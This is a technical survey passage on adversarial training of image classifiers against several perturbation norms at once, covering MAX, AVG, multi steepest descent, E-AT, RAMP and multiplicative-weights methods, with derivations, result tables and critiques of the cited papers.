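Union accuracy counts only the images that withstand every attack family. To raise it directly, a trainer can take the robust objective of Mądry and colleagues and let the attacker choose the family as well as the perturbation. For families S₁ to S_k, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{j}\;\max_{\delta\in S_j}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

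If L were 1 for an incorrect label and 0 for a correct one, the expectation would equal the true union error. Training uses cross-entropy instead because it has useful gradients. A lower objective therefore usually means higher union accuracy, but does not guarantee it.

### MAX and AVG

Tramèr and Boneh introduced two ways to extend adversarial training to several families. The first, MAX, works as follows:

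1. For each training image, run a separate attack for each family against the current network.
2. Compute the loss on each perturbed image.
3. Keep the perturbed image with the highest loss and discard the others.
4. Update the weights on a batch of the images kept.

AVG runs the same attacks but updates the weights on all the perturbed images. It therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{\delta\in S_j}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right],$$

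which corresponds to average accuracy.

The two objectives can rank networks differently. Suppose that, in a two-class problem with three attack families, network P has a loss of 0.6 on an image under every attack, while network Q has losses of 0.05, 0.05 and 1.6. Q is better under AVG because its mean loss is 0.57, compared with 0.6 for P, but P is better under MAX because its highest loss is 0.6, compared with 1.6 for Q. With two classes, a loss below 0.69 means the predicted label is correct, so P classifies the image correctly under all three attacks and Q misclassifies it under one.

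On CIFAR-10 with pixel l-infinity and l1 attacks, Tramèr and Boneh trained their best joint network with MAX. Its union accuracy was 61.1%, below the 66.2% possible if joint training did not reduce robustness. Their AVG network reached 59.4%. When they replaced l1 with rotations and translations, MAX had the higher union accuracy (65.7% versus 65.2%) and AVG had the higher average accuracy (73.0% versus 72.4%). This pattern is consistent with the two objectives, but the gaps are too small to be strong evidence on 1,000 test images.

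All these networks reached 100% accuracy on the perturbed training images but did not generalise well enough to new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorise more because they fail to find features that withstand both kinds of attack.

### Multi steepest descent

If every separate attack found the highest loss in its own ball, MAX would find the highest loss in the union, and no combined attack could do better. In practice each attack takes a limited number of steps and can stop at a local peak. Maini and colleagues point out that separate attacks also ignore the extra room that the other balls provide. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation using all the norms:

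1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. For each norm, take its steepest step from δ and project the result onto its ball. This gives one candidate per norm.
4. Compute the loss for every candidate, and replace δ with the candidate that has the highest loss.
5. Return to the gradient calculation. After a set number of rounds, train the network on x + δ.

If v_p is the step for norm p and P_p the projection onto its ball, each round computes

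$$\delta_p=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p\big)\ \text{ for each } p,\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p),\,y\big).$$

In this example, the image has two pixels, both far below maximum brightness. The current perturbation is (0.2, 0.1), its loss is 1.2, the gradient is (3, 1) and every step has size 0.2. For simplicity, the l1 step changes only one pixel. The losses in the table are invented.

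| Norm and radius | After the step | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.3 | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.30) | 1.5 |
| l2, 0.35 | (0.39, 0.16) | (0.32, 0.14) | 1.7 |
| l1, 0.4 | (0.40, 0.10) | (0.35, 0.05) | 1.6 |

MSD keeps the l2 candidate, (0.32, 0.14). Its largest change exceeds the l-infinity radius of 0.3, and its l1 norm of 0.46 exceeds the l1 radius of 0.4. The next l-infinity and l1 steps therefore start from a point that a separate l-infinity or l1 attack could never reach, and they may lead to a higher local maximum of the loss inside their own balls.

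The final perturbation always lies in one of the balls, so MSD does not search the mixtures of families that an affine attack allows. It is also not guaranteed to beat the separate attacks. At each step it moves to the candidate with the highest loss, even if that loss is lower than the current perturbation's, and this choice may lead to a lower peak later.

A trainer could add DCT families to MSD by computing their steps and projections on DCT coefficients, then transforming each candidate back into pixels. At the CIFAR-10 radii that Awasthi and colleagues use, four candidates per round would cover all the distinct constraints, because the l2 ball lies inside both l1 balls and so needs no candidate of its own.

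MSD takes less computation than MAX because all the candidates share one gradient. Each round needs one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient and one forward pass per candidate to compute its loss. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) timed one epoch, or pass through the training images, on an 18-layer network. Training against l-infinity alone took 151 seconds. Training against three norms took 306 seconds with MSD, 466 with MAX and 479 with AVG.

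MAX and AVG require more computation as the number of families grows. Running all six of Awasthi and colleagues' training attacks would take 4 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 80 gradient calculations per image at each weight update, compared with 10 for one l-infinity attack.

### First results over three pixel norms

Maini and colleagues trained networks with all three methods. They tested them the same way as their specialists, on the first 1,000 test images and with ten restarts of most attacks. On CIFAR-10, the radii were 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. On MNIST, they were 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1. All accuracies are percentages.

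| Dataset and method | Natural accuracy | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| MNIST, MAX | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MNIST, AVG | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

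MSD has the highest union accuracy, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.3 on MNIST. MAX should do better than AVG on this measure because it targets the right objective. It does on MNIST, but it trails AVG by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to MAX converging to a poor local solution.

The MNIST results also depend heavily on the training settings. In the search where Maini and colleagues found gradient masking, only 10% of the MAX networks exceeded 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50%. AVG was even more sensitive than MAX. The MSD network in the table had fewer threshold filters than the other two.

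To train MAX and AVG reasonably well on MNIST, the team had to strengthen the l1 attack, with more restarts for MAX and a larger training radius for AVG. Changing the relative step sizes could correct an imbalance between the norms in MSD, but it did not help MAX or AVG.

The table gives one network per method, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. A careful search over settings may also have helped some methods more than others.

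### Covering l2 by training on l1 and l-infinity

Croce and Hein's method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), does not train on l2 attacks. The argument for leaving them out is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the score w·x + b has absolute value m, so an attacker has to change it by m to flip the label. An l1 attack of radius ε₁ can change the score by at most ε₁‖w‖∞, and an l-infinity attack of radius ε∞ can change it by at most ε∞‖w‖₁. If neither attack can flip the label, then ‖w‖∞ ≤ m/ε₁ and ‖w‖₁ ≤ m/ε∞.

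The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of all the weights, both in absolute value. This gives

$$\|w\|_2^2\;\le\;\|w\|_\infty\,\|w\|_1\;\le\;\frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

An l2 attack of radius ε₂ changes the score by at most ε₂‖w‖₂, so it also cannot flip the label if ε₂ is below √(ε₁ε∞).

For ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 radii in this line of work, the limit is 0.614, which exceeds the usual l2 radius of 0.5. Croce and Hein use a slightly sharper formula that gives almost the same value here, although their paper prints 0.6178. The largest l2 ball inside the union of the two balls has a radius of only 0.219. The rest of the protection comes from the points between the balls, because a linear classifier that is correct on both balls must also be correct on those points.

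Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested the idea by training networks with several pairs of radii, from ε∞ = 16/255 and ε₁ = 6 to ε∞ = 4/255 and ε₁ = 24, all with the same product ε₁ε∞. The largest l2 ball inside the union of the l1 and l∞ balls has a radius of 0.13 for the first pair and 0.44 for the last. The networks had similar curves of l2 accuracy against radius, whereas their l2 robustness should have differed greatly if only that ball mattered.

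The condition does not hold at the MNIST radii of Maini and colleagues, because √(10 × 0.3) is 1.73, which is less than the l2 radius of 2. The argument therefore does not justify leaving out l2 there, even for a linear classifier.

E-AT runs only one attack on each batch of images, so an epoch took 160 seconds on the same network, almost as little as training on l-infinity alone. It chooses the attack at random, with probability

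$$\Pr(p)=\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\},$$

where e_p is the running average of the training error under attack p. If the errors are 60% for l1 and 40% for l-infinity, the next batch gets an l1 attack with probability 0.6. The trainer already has these errors from earlier batches and needs no extra attacks to compute them.

This adjustment matters most for fine-tuning, which briefly trains an already trained network towards a new goal. When Croce and Hein trained networks from scratch, choosing the two norms equally often already worked well.

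### MAX and MSD under stronger attacks

Croce and Hein retrained all the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 18-layer network design that Maini and colleagues used. They also included stochastic adversarial training (SAT), a method Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2021 that picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. They tested every network with two versions of Auto-PGD in each norm. The radii are 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, and the results are averages over three runs.

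| Method | Union | Average | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 44.0 | 53.4 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 45.7 | 80.4 |
| MSD | 43.9 | 53.4 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 44.9 | 81.1 |
| E-AT | 42.4 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 66.4 | 43.0 | 81.9 |
| SAT | 40.4 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 40.7 | 83.9 |
| AVG | 40.1 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 40.8 | 84.6 |

MSD's union accuracy is 3.1 points below the 47.0% that Maini and colleagues reported. The stronger attacks are one likely reason, but the network was also newly trained, and the l-infinity radius is slightly larger (0.031 instead of 0.03). The comparison therefore does not measure how far the original network's accuracy would fall under Auto-PGD.

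MAX changes more, rising from 34.9% to 44.0% despite the stronger test and matching MSD. The earlier MAX network must have been poorly trained, as its sensitivity to settings already suggested. Separate attacks can evidently produce good enough perturbations for training, so MSD's remaining advantage over MAX is that it takes about a third less time.

MAX and MSD have the highest union accuracy but the lowest average accuracy and the lowest natural accuracy. They are more accurate than the other methods against l-infinity, the hardest of the three attacks for these networks, and less accurate against l1. E-AT takes roughly half as long to train as MSD, and its union accuracy is about 1.5 points lower. All five methods have far higher union accuracy than the specialists, which score 6.3% for l-infinity, 20.9% for l2 and 22.1% for l1.

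Fine-tuning the l-infinity specialist for three epochs brought its union accuracy close to that of full training: 42.2% with E-AT, 42.2% with MAX and 42.6% with MSD. Anyone who already has a specialist can therefore get most of the benefit of full training with a small fraction of the compute.

### Preserving the first norm while learning the second

Fine-tuning an l-infinity specialist on l1 perturbations quickly destroys some of its l-infinity robustness. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, measured a large loss after a single epoch, both with l1 perturbations alone and with E-AT. Their method, RAMP, adds a penalty to counter it. For each batch, RAMP works as follows:

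1. Attack every image separately in l-infinity and l1 with Auto-PGD.
2. Find the images that the network still labels correctly under the l-infinity attack.
3. For those images, measure how far the label probabilities under the l1 attack differ from those under the l-infinity attack.
4. Add this difference, times a constant λ, to the MAX loss over the two attacks, and update the weights.

If p and q are the label probabilities under the l-infinity and l1 attacks, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is 0.21 for p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and zero when p and q are equal. The penalty pushes the network to classify an image correctly under l1 if it already does so under l-infinity, as union accuracy requires.

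RAMP is also designed to recover accuracy on unperturbed images. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on unperturbed images and another on perturbed ones, then compares the two weight changes layer by layer. In layers where the changes point in broadly similar directions, it mixes some of the change from unperturbed images into the change from perturbed ones. The training on unperturbed images adds about 6 seconds to a 78-second epoch.

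Jiang and Singh choose the pair of norms by comparing the volumes of the three balls and keeping the two largest, and they report that this selects l-infinity and l1 at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. By the standard volume formulas, however, the l2 ball of radius 0.5 is larger than the l1 ball of radius 12 in 3,072 dimensions, so the rule would select l-infinity and l2. A better reason for pairing l-infinity with l1 is that the l-infinity specialist is 6.3% accurate against l1 attacks, compared with 59.7% against l2.

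When used to train the 18-layer network from scratch, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6 ± 0.6% with λ = 5 and 44.0 ± 0.2% with λ = 2. Jiang and Singh compare this with Croce and Hein's results for the older methods, including 44.0 ± 0.7% for MAX. They tested RAMP with the full AutoAttack suite, which is at least as strong as the two versions of Auto-PGD alone, so RAMP's test may have been slightly harder. Even so, its 0.6-point lead over MAX with λ = 5 is no larger than the spread between runs.

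The methods differ more at other radii. Jiang and Singh ran all three methods themselves at those radii, using AutoAttack. The table gives union accuracies for training from scratch on CIFAR-10.

| Radii (l-infinity, l2, l1) | Largest l2 radius covered by the linear argument | E-AT | MAX | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 0.31 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 59.1 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 0.61 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

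In both rows, the l2 radius is larger than the linear argument covers. This hurts E-AT in the second row, where its l2 accuracy is 25.5%, ten points below MAX's, and determines its union accuracy. In the first row, E-AT's l2 accuracy is 64.1%, slightly above MAX's, and l1 attacks lower its accuracy more than l2 attacks do. So when the l2 radius is too large, the linear argument no longer justifies leaving l2 out of training, but leaving it out does not always lower l2 robustness.

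### Large networks and ImageNet

Fine-tuning made it practical to train large networks for several norms. Croce and Hein produced what they believe were the first classifiers with measured robustness to all three norms on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs. They used radii of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1, so the l2 radius equals √(ε₁ε∞).

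One epoch of E-AT raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 l-infinity specialist from 0.0% to 21.7% and lowered its natural accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0%. For XCiT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), union accuracy rose from 2.7% to 26.7%. The ResNet-50 reached a higher union accuracy, 23.1%, when it started as an l2 specialist. On ImageNet, the l1 attack is the hardest to resist at these radii, and the l2 specialist already had some l1 robustness.

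Jiang and Singh took several networks already trained against l-infinity perturbations, fine-tuned them with both E-AT and RAMP, and tested them with AutoAttack on the full test sets. One of them, WideResNet-70-16, is a very large network that had been trained on extra images.

| Dataset and network | Natural accuracy, E-AT | Natural accuracy, RAMP | Union, E-AT | Union, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
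| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4 | 66.0 | 23.4 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 17.8 | 20.9 |

RAMP scores highest in every row, but its ImageNet margins are uncertain. Jiang and Singh's E-AT networks score lower than those Croce and Hein trained from the same starting networks at the same radii, by 3.3 points on XCiT-S and 3.9 on ResNet-50. Against Croce and Hein's figures, RAMP's lead on XCiT-S shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.4, and RAMP trails by 0.8 points on ResNet-50.

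The two sets of E-AT results differ mostly in l1, where the ResNet-50 accuracy is 24.0% in one paper and 18.8% in the other. AutoAttack may have found more l1 perturbations, or the l1 part of the training may have worked less well the second time. Testing both teams' networks with the same attacks would show which explanation is right. On CIFAR-10, the two sets agree to within two points.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

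RAMP's 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet are still a useful reference point, because more recent papers mostly change the radii, the dataset or the definition of the score. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with MSD, E-AT and RAMP, but defines "Union" as the average of the l-infinity and l2 accuracies. That average can never be lower than the true union accuracy over the same two attacks, so its figures aren't comparable with the others. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to RAMP, and reports the best union accuracy at the two unusual sets of radii in the earlier table, where the l-infinity radius is small or the l2 radius is large.

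The optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, can matter as much as the choice of perturbations. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks on l1 and l-infinity attacks, picking one norm at random for each batch. On the 18-layer network, the best union accuracy was 40.4% with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice, 39.3% with the newer Muon optimizer and 36.5% with AdamW. The 3.9-point gap between stochastic gradient descent and AdamW equals the gap between MAX and AVG in Croce and Hein's comparison.

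When training stops can matter even more. Yan and colleagues trained a large convolutional network with Muon, and its union accuracy fell from 39.2% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the end of training because its l1 accuracy collapsed. Its accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 76.4% to 86.5% over the same period, so someone tracking only that measure would have seen an improvement. Picking the best checkpoint requires attacking a validation set during training. The team chose checkpoints by l-infinity accuracy alone and warns that this may bias its results.

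The same team trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs instead of fine-tuning it for one epoch. On 2,000 validation images, union accuracy was 20.2% at the best checkpoint and 7.8% at the last. The paper misprints its ImageNet radii, giving an l2 radius of 2 for both the l-infinity and the l1 attack, so the result cannot be ranked against those of E-AT and RAMP. Still, nothing in the result suggests that longer training now outperforms brief fine-tuning.

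The most recent method drops the idea that one set of weights must handle every norm. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train an l1 specialist and an l-infinity specialist, then find a curve of networks between them in the space of possible weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the specialists' weights, the points on the curve are

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

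and training adjusts only the bend ω. For each batch, the trainer picks a random point on the curve and trains the network there on MSD perturbations. Networks near each end of the curve resist that end's norm best, while l2 robustness peaks in between.

Zhang and Wang then take four networks from the curve: the best on unperturbed images and the best against each norm. They copy a few layers from each into a single classifier. For every image, small routing networks choose one of the four versions of each copied layer. An attacker may try to steer an image towards the wrong version, so the method considers only networks on the curve whose lowest accuracy across the three norms is within two percentage points of the best.

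Under AutoAttack, this raised union accuracy by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and by 2.13 points on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with the better of MSD and an earlier curve method. MSD's union accuracy on CIFAR-100 can be no higher than its l-infinity accuracy of 17.6%, so a gain of two points is proportionally large. The comparison leaves out RAMP and E-AT. The routers make abrupt choices that gradients give little information about, so an adaptive attack on the routers would be a valuable further test.

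### Attacks beyond the training norms

All these methods train on pixel perturbations, but one experiment partly tests whether they also help in the DCT basis. Croce and Hein trained larger CIFAR-10 networks with each method and attacked them in eight ways not used in training, including one that perturbs JPEG coefficients within an l-infinity limit.

| Training | JPEG l-infinity attack | Union of eight unfamiliar attacks |
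|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| l2 only | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| l1 only | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| AVG | 30.4 | 10.9 |
| MSD | 33.4 | 12.9 |
| MAX | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| E-AT | 38.7 | 15.9 |

Training on several pixel norms protects better against the JPEG attack than training on any one of them. Against this attack, the model trained only on l1 is five times as accurate as the one trained only on l-infinity. This fits the geometry of the cosine transform, where small changes to every coefficient can add up at a few pixels. But results for the JPEG attack are not a substitute for results on the DCT l-infinity family, and the experiment includes no l1 limit on coefficients. The experiment gives no evidence that pixel training alone is enough for robustness in the DCT basis.

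## Training on one family at a time with adaptive weights

Choosing the worst perturbation of each image requires running every attack on every image. Awasthi and colleagues avoid most of that cost by training for minimum accuracy instead of union accuracy. Write the expected loss under family i as

$$F_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_i}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

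The trainer then looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_i\;F_i(\theta).$$

As in MAX, the maximum over perturbations is inside the expectation, so the attacker adapts the perturbation to each image. But the maximum over families, which is also inside the expectation in MAX, is now outside it, so the attacker has to use one family for the whole dataset, as in minimum accuracy.

The new objective can miss a difference in union accuracy. Suppose there are two images and two families, and the loss is 1.0 when an attack succeeds and 0.1 when it fails. Family A fools network P on the first image only, and family B fools it on the second image only. Both families fool network Q on the first image only. For both networks, each family has a mean loss of 0.55 and a robust accuracy of 50%, so the new objective has the same value for both. But P has a union accuracy of 0%, while Q has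 50%. The MAX objective is 1.0 for P and 0.55 for Q, so it does reflect the difference.

### A game over networks and families

The objective describes a two-player game. One player picks the network weights θ to minimise F_i(θ), and the other picks the family i to maximise it. If the second player always picked the same family, the first could choose a network specialised for that family. The second player therefore does better by picking families at random with suitable probabilities, and the first may also need to randomise over networks.

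The two CIFAR-10 l-infinity specialists are an example, with error rates as the payoffs. The pixel specialist is less accurate against DCT attacks, at 27.3%, and the DCT specialist is less accurate against pixel attacks, at 11.8%. Using the pixel specialist with probability 0.71 and the DCT specialist otherwise gives an expected accuracy of 34.5% against either family. This holds only if the attacker commits to a family before the specialist is drawn. An attacker who sees which specialist is in use can reduce expected accuracy to about 22.7%.

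In a full game the first player can choose any network, and nobody can list them all. Awasthi and colleagues instead approximate the solution over many rounds with the multiplicative-weights method, a standard technique from online learning. Each family has a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1. In round t, the trainer divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities p_{t,i}, finds a network θ_t with a low weighted loss Σ p_{t,i}F_i(θ), and updates every family's weight:

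$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\,e^{\eta F_i(\theta_t)}.$$

The constant η controls how quickly the probabilities change in response to the losses. Suppose two families have losses of 1.2 and 0.8 in the first round, and η = 0.5. Their weights become e^0.6 = 1.822 and e^0.4 = 1.492, so their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The next network is trained with slightly more emphasis on the first family. If its losses on the two families are 0.9 and 1.0, the weights become e^1.05 = 2.858 and e^0.9 = 2.460, and the probabilities shift to 0.54 and 0.46. The first family keeps the larger probability despite its lower current loss, because the weights depend on the total loss over all rounds.

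### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 4.2 of Awasthi and colleagues makes two assumptions. Every family loss must lie between 0 and some bound R, and the trainer must have a solver that gets within κ of the lowest possible weighted loss, whatever the weights. With k families and a suitable η, a number of rounds T proportional to R² log k/τ² then gives networks θ₁, …, θ_T that satisfy

$$\max_i\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_i(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_iF_i(\theta)+\tau+\kappa.$$

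For any fixed family, the expected loss of a network picked at random from the T networks is therefore at most τ + κ above the lowest possible worst-case loss.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, W_t. At each update, this sum is multiplied by the average of e^{ηF_j(θ_t)} under the current probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities confined to an interval, gives

$$W_{t+1}\;\le\;W_t\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_jp_{t,j}F_j(\theta_t)+\frac{\eta^2R^2}{8}\Big).$$

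The sum starts at k and ends no lower than the final weight of any single family i, which is the exponential of η times that family's total loss. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

$$\frac1T\sum_tF_i(\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\sum_jp_{t,j}F_j(\theta_t)+\frac{\ln k}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta R^2}{8}.$$

By the second assumption, the weighted loss in each round is at most κ above the lowest possible weighted loss. That minimum is at most min_θ max_i F_i(θ), because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. Setting η = 4τ/R² and T = R² ln k/(2τ²) makes the last two terms add up to τ, which completes the proof. Awasthi and colleagues cite a general theorem for the first step. They set η proportional to τ/R, which fits an update that first divides each loss by R.

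The theorem's second part replaces the random choice with an ensemble f̂, which averages the outputs of all T networks. It requires the loss to be convex in those outputs, meaning that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Cross-entropy is convex in the label probabilities. If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their mean loss is 1.20, but the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. Applying this to every perturbation gives

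$$F_i(\hat f)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_i}\frac1T\sum_tL\big(f_{\theta_t}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_tF_i(\theta_t).$$

The second inequality holds because attacking each network separately does at least as much damage as attacking them all with one shared perturbation. The printed proof moves the maximum over perturbations outside the expectation at this step. That would bound the loss from using a single perturbation on every image, and this loss can be smaller than F_i. Keeping the maximum inside the expectation repairs the proof and leaves the theorem unchanged.

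Neither part bounds union accuracy, as networks P and Q show. Neither guarantees anything about a single network from the sequence, or about a network made by averaging the parameters of several. The assumptions are also hard to meet, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and no known solver comes provably close to the best neural network for a weighted sum of adversarial losses.

Even with a perfect solver, the guarantee would be loose for a realistic number of rounds. With six families and R = 2.3, the loss from guessing evenly among ten labels, getting τ down to 0.1 takes 474 rounds. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 40, for which the smallest τ from this derivation is 0.34. The theorem motivates the training method, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

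### The practical version

The version that Awasthi and colleagues actually ran replaces the solver with ordinary adversarial training:

1. Set every family's weight to 1, and reserve 10% of the training images for validation.
2. For each mini-batch, draw one family using the current probabilities, attack the images with it, and update the network on the results.
3. After r epochs, measure each family's loss on the validation images and multiply its weight by the exponential of η times that loss.
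4. Return to the mini-batches. After T rounds, average the network parameters from the last h rounds.

Drawing one family per mini-batch is a reasonable shortcut. If family i is drawn with probability pᵢ, the average update follows the gradient of Σ pᵢF_i(θ), the weighted loss that the theorem's solver would minimise. The team trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, with five per round, and for 60 epochs on MNIST, with three per round over 20 rounds.

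The paper does not give η, although it has a large effect over many rounds. With η = 0.5, a family whose validation loss is 0.5 higher than another's in every round ends up about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn after 40 rounds. This helps with a redundant family such as l2 on CIFAR-10, which the method can gradually stop training on. But if the network later loses robustness to a family that is no longer being drawn, that family needs many rounds of high loss before it is likely to be drawn again.

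### Round robin and greedy choice

The paper compares this method with round-robin and greedy training. Round robin moves to the next family after every mini-batch, while greedy training spends r epochs on the family with the highest validation loss. Both keep the final network without averaging parameters. The table gives minimum and union accuracies in percent, where h is the number of checkpoints averaged. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST attacks had no restarts.

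| Method | CIFAR-10 minimum | CIFAR-10 union | MNIST minimum | MNIST union | Tiny ImageNet minimum | Tiny ImageNet union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 29.99 ± 1.49 | 29.70 ± 1.42 | 9.76 ± 8.69 | 3.72 ± 4.96 | 12.54 ± 0.20 | 12.10 ± 0.27 |
| Greedy | 34.62 ± 5.60 | 31.95 ± 4.55 | 22.13 ± 17.17 | 12.32 ± 9.80 | 13.42 ± 3.63 | 11.90 ± 3.05 |
| Multiplicative weights, h = 1 | 35.70 ± 6.36 | 33.17 ± 5.95 | 57.64 ± 7.83 | 35.30 ± 4.48 | 14.80 ± 0.26 | 14.04 ± 0.24 |
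| Multiplicative weights, h = 3 | 39.13 ± 1.74 | 36.18 ± 1.89 | 57.57 ± 8.46 | 35.87 ± 6.69 | 14.97 ± 0.25 | 14.20 ± 0.18 |

Awasthi and colleagues say that round robin trains too often on attacks the network already resists. On CIFAR-10, it uses a third of its batches for the two redundant l2 families. It has the lowest accuracy of the four methods against pixel l-infinity, the family that needs the most training.

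The round-robin baseline may also have a bug. The printed pseudocode updates the family index as (index + 1) mod k + 1, which for six families visits only the first, third and fifth. The correct rule is index mod k + 1. This could be a misprint that didn't affect the experiment, but it is worth checking the released code before reproducing it, because training on only half the families would make round robin unfairly weak.

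Greedy choice has the opposite fault of ignoring the family with the second-highest loss. If two families have validation losses of 1.20 and 1.19, greedy choice trains only on the first for the next five epochs, whereas one multiplicative update from equal weights leaves their probabilities almost equal. This fault is clearest in the supplementary experiment with pixel l-infinity, pixel l2 and rotations. The greedy networks reached 61.3% against rotations but only 24.9% against pixel l-infinity, where the spread was 22.3 points. Their union accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 12.0% for round robin and 21.0% for multiplicative weights with h = 3.

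### Checkpoint averaging and the ensemble check

On CIFAR-10, much of the multiplicative-weights method's advantage comes from averaging checkpoints. With h = 1 (no averaging), its union accuracy is 1.2 points above greedy's, and both vary by about five points between runs. Averaging the last three checkpoints (h = 3) adds 3.0 points and cuts the spread from 5.95 to 1.89. Round robin and greedy were run without averaging, so comparing them with the h = 3 version tests the weighting method and the averaging together.

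Averaging can help without adaptive weights. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, kept a running average of the network parameters while training on three pixel norms. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 points for MAX, AVG, MSD and SAT. Averaging checkpoints might therefore bring round robin or greedy closer to the multiplicative-weights method, though averaging would have more instability to remove from greedy.

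Tiny ImageNet gives cleaner evidence that the adaptive weights themselves help. With h = 1, union accuracy is 14.04%, compared with 12.10% for round robin, and both spreads are below 0.3 points. Averaging adds only 0.16 points. The gain from the adaptive weights is small in absolute terms, and networks trained with any of the four methods misclassify more than 85% of images under the union attack.

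Averaging parameters also departs from the theorem, which averages outputs. The guarantee would hold for both kinds of average if the loss were convex in the parameters. A neural network's loss is not, so Awasthi and colleagues tested the substitution by comparing the averaged network with an ensemble of the same three checkpoints.

| Last three checkpoints | CIFAR-10 minimum | CIFAR-10 union | MNIST minimum | MNIST union |
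|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters averaged | 39.13 ± 1.74 | 36.18 ± 1.89 | 57.57 ± 8.46 | 35.87 ± 6.69 |
| Outputs averaged (ensemble) | 40.52 ± 1.28 | 37.76 ± 1.30 | 57.23 ± 8.51 | 35.54 ± 6.69 |

The paper calls the loss from averaging parameters negligible. On MNIST there is no loss, but on CIFAR-10 the ensemble does better than the averaged network against all six families, and its union accuracy is 1.6 points higher, which is half the gain from checkpoint averaging. However, the ensemble has to run three networks on every image. The comparison also covers only three of the 40 networks that the theorem would combine.

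The December 2020 preprint by Awasthi and colleagues shows the opposite result because its two column labels are swapped. The labels are correct in the published CVPR version. The main results confirm this, since they use averaged parameters and give the same 36.18%.

### Variation between runs

The MNIST networks vary so much that their mean accuracy may not describe any actual network. The greedy method's natural accuracy averages 77.2%, with a spread of 37.6 points. Awasthi and colleagues averaged their training times over five runs. If the accuracies also come from five runs and the spread is a standard deviation, four networks near 94% and one at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, would produce these values. Round robin's natural accuracy averages 60.9%, with a spread of 32.3 points, so at least some of its networks also failed to recognize ordinary digits.

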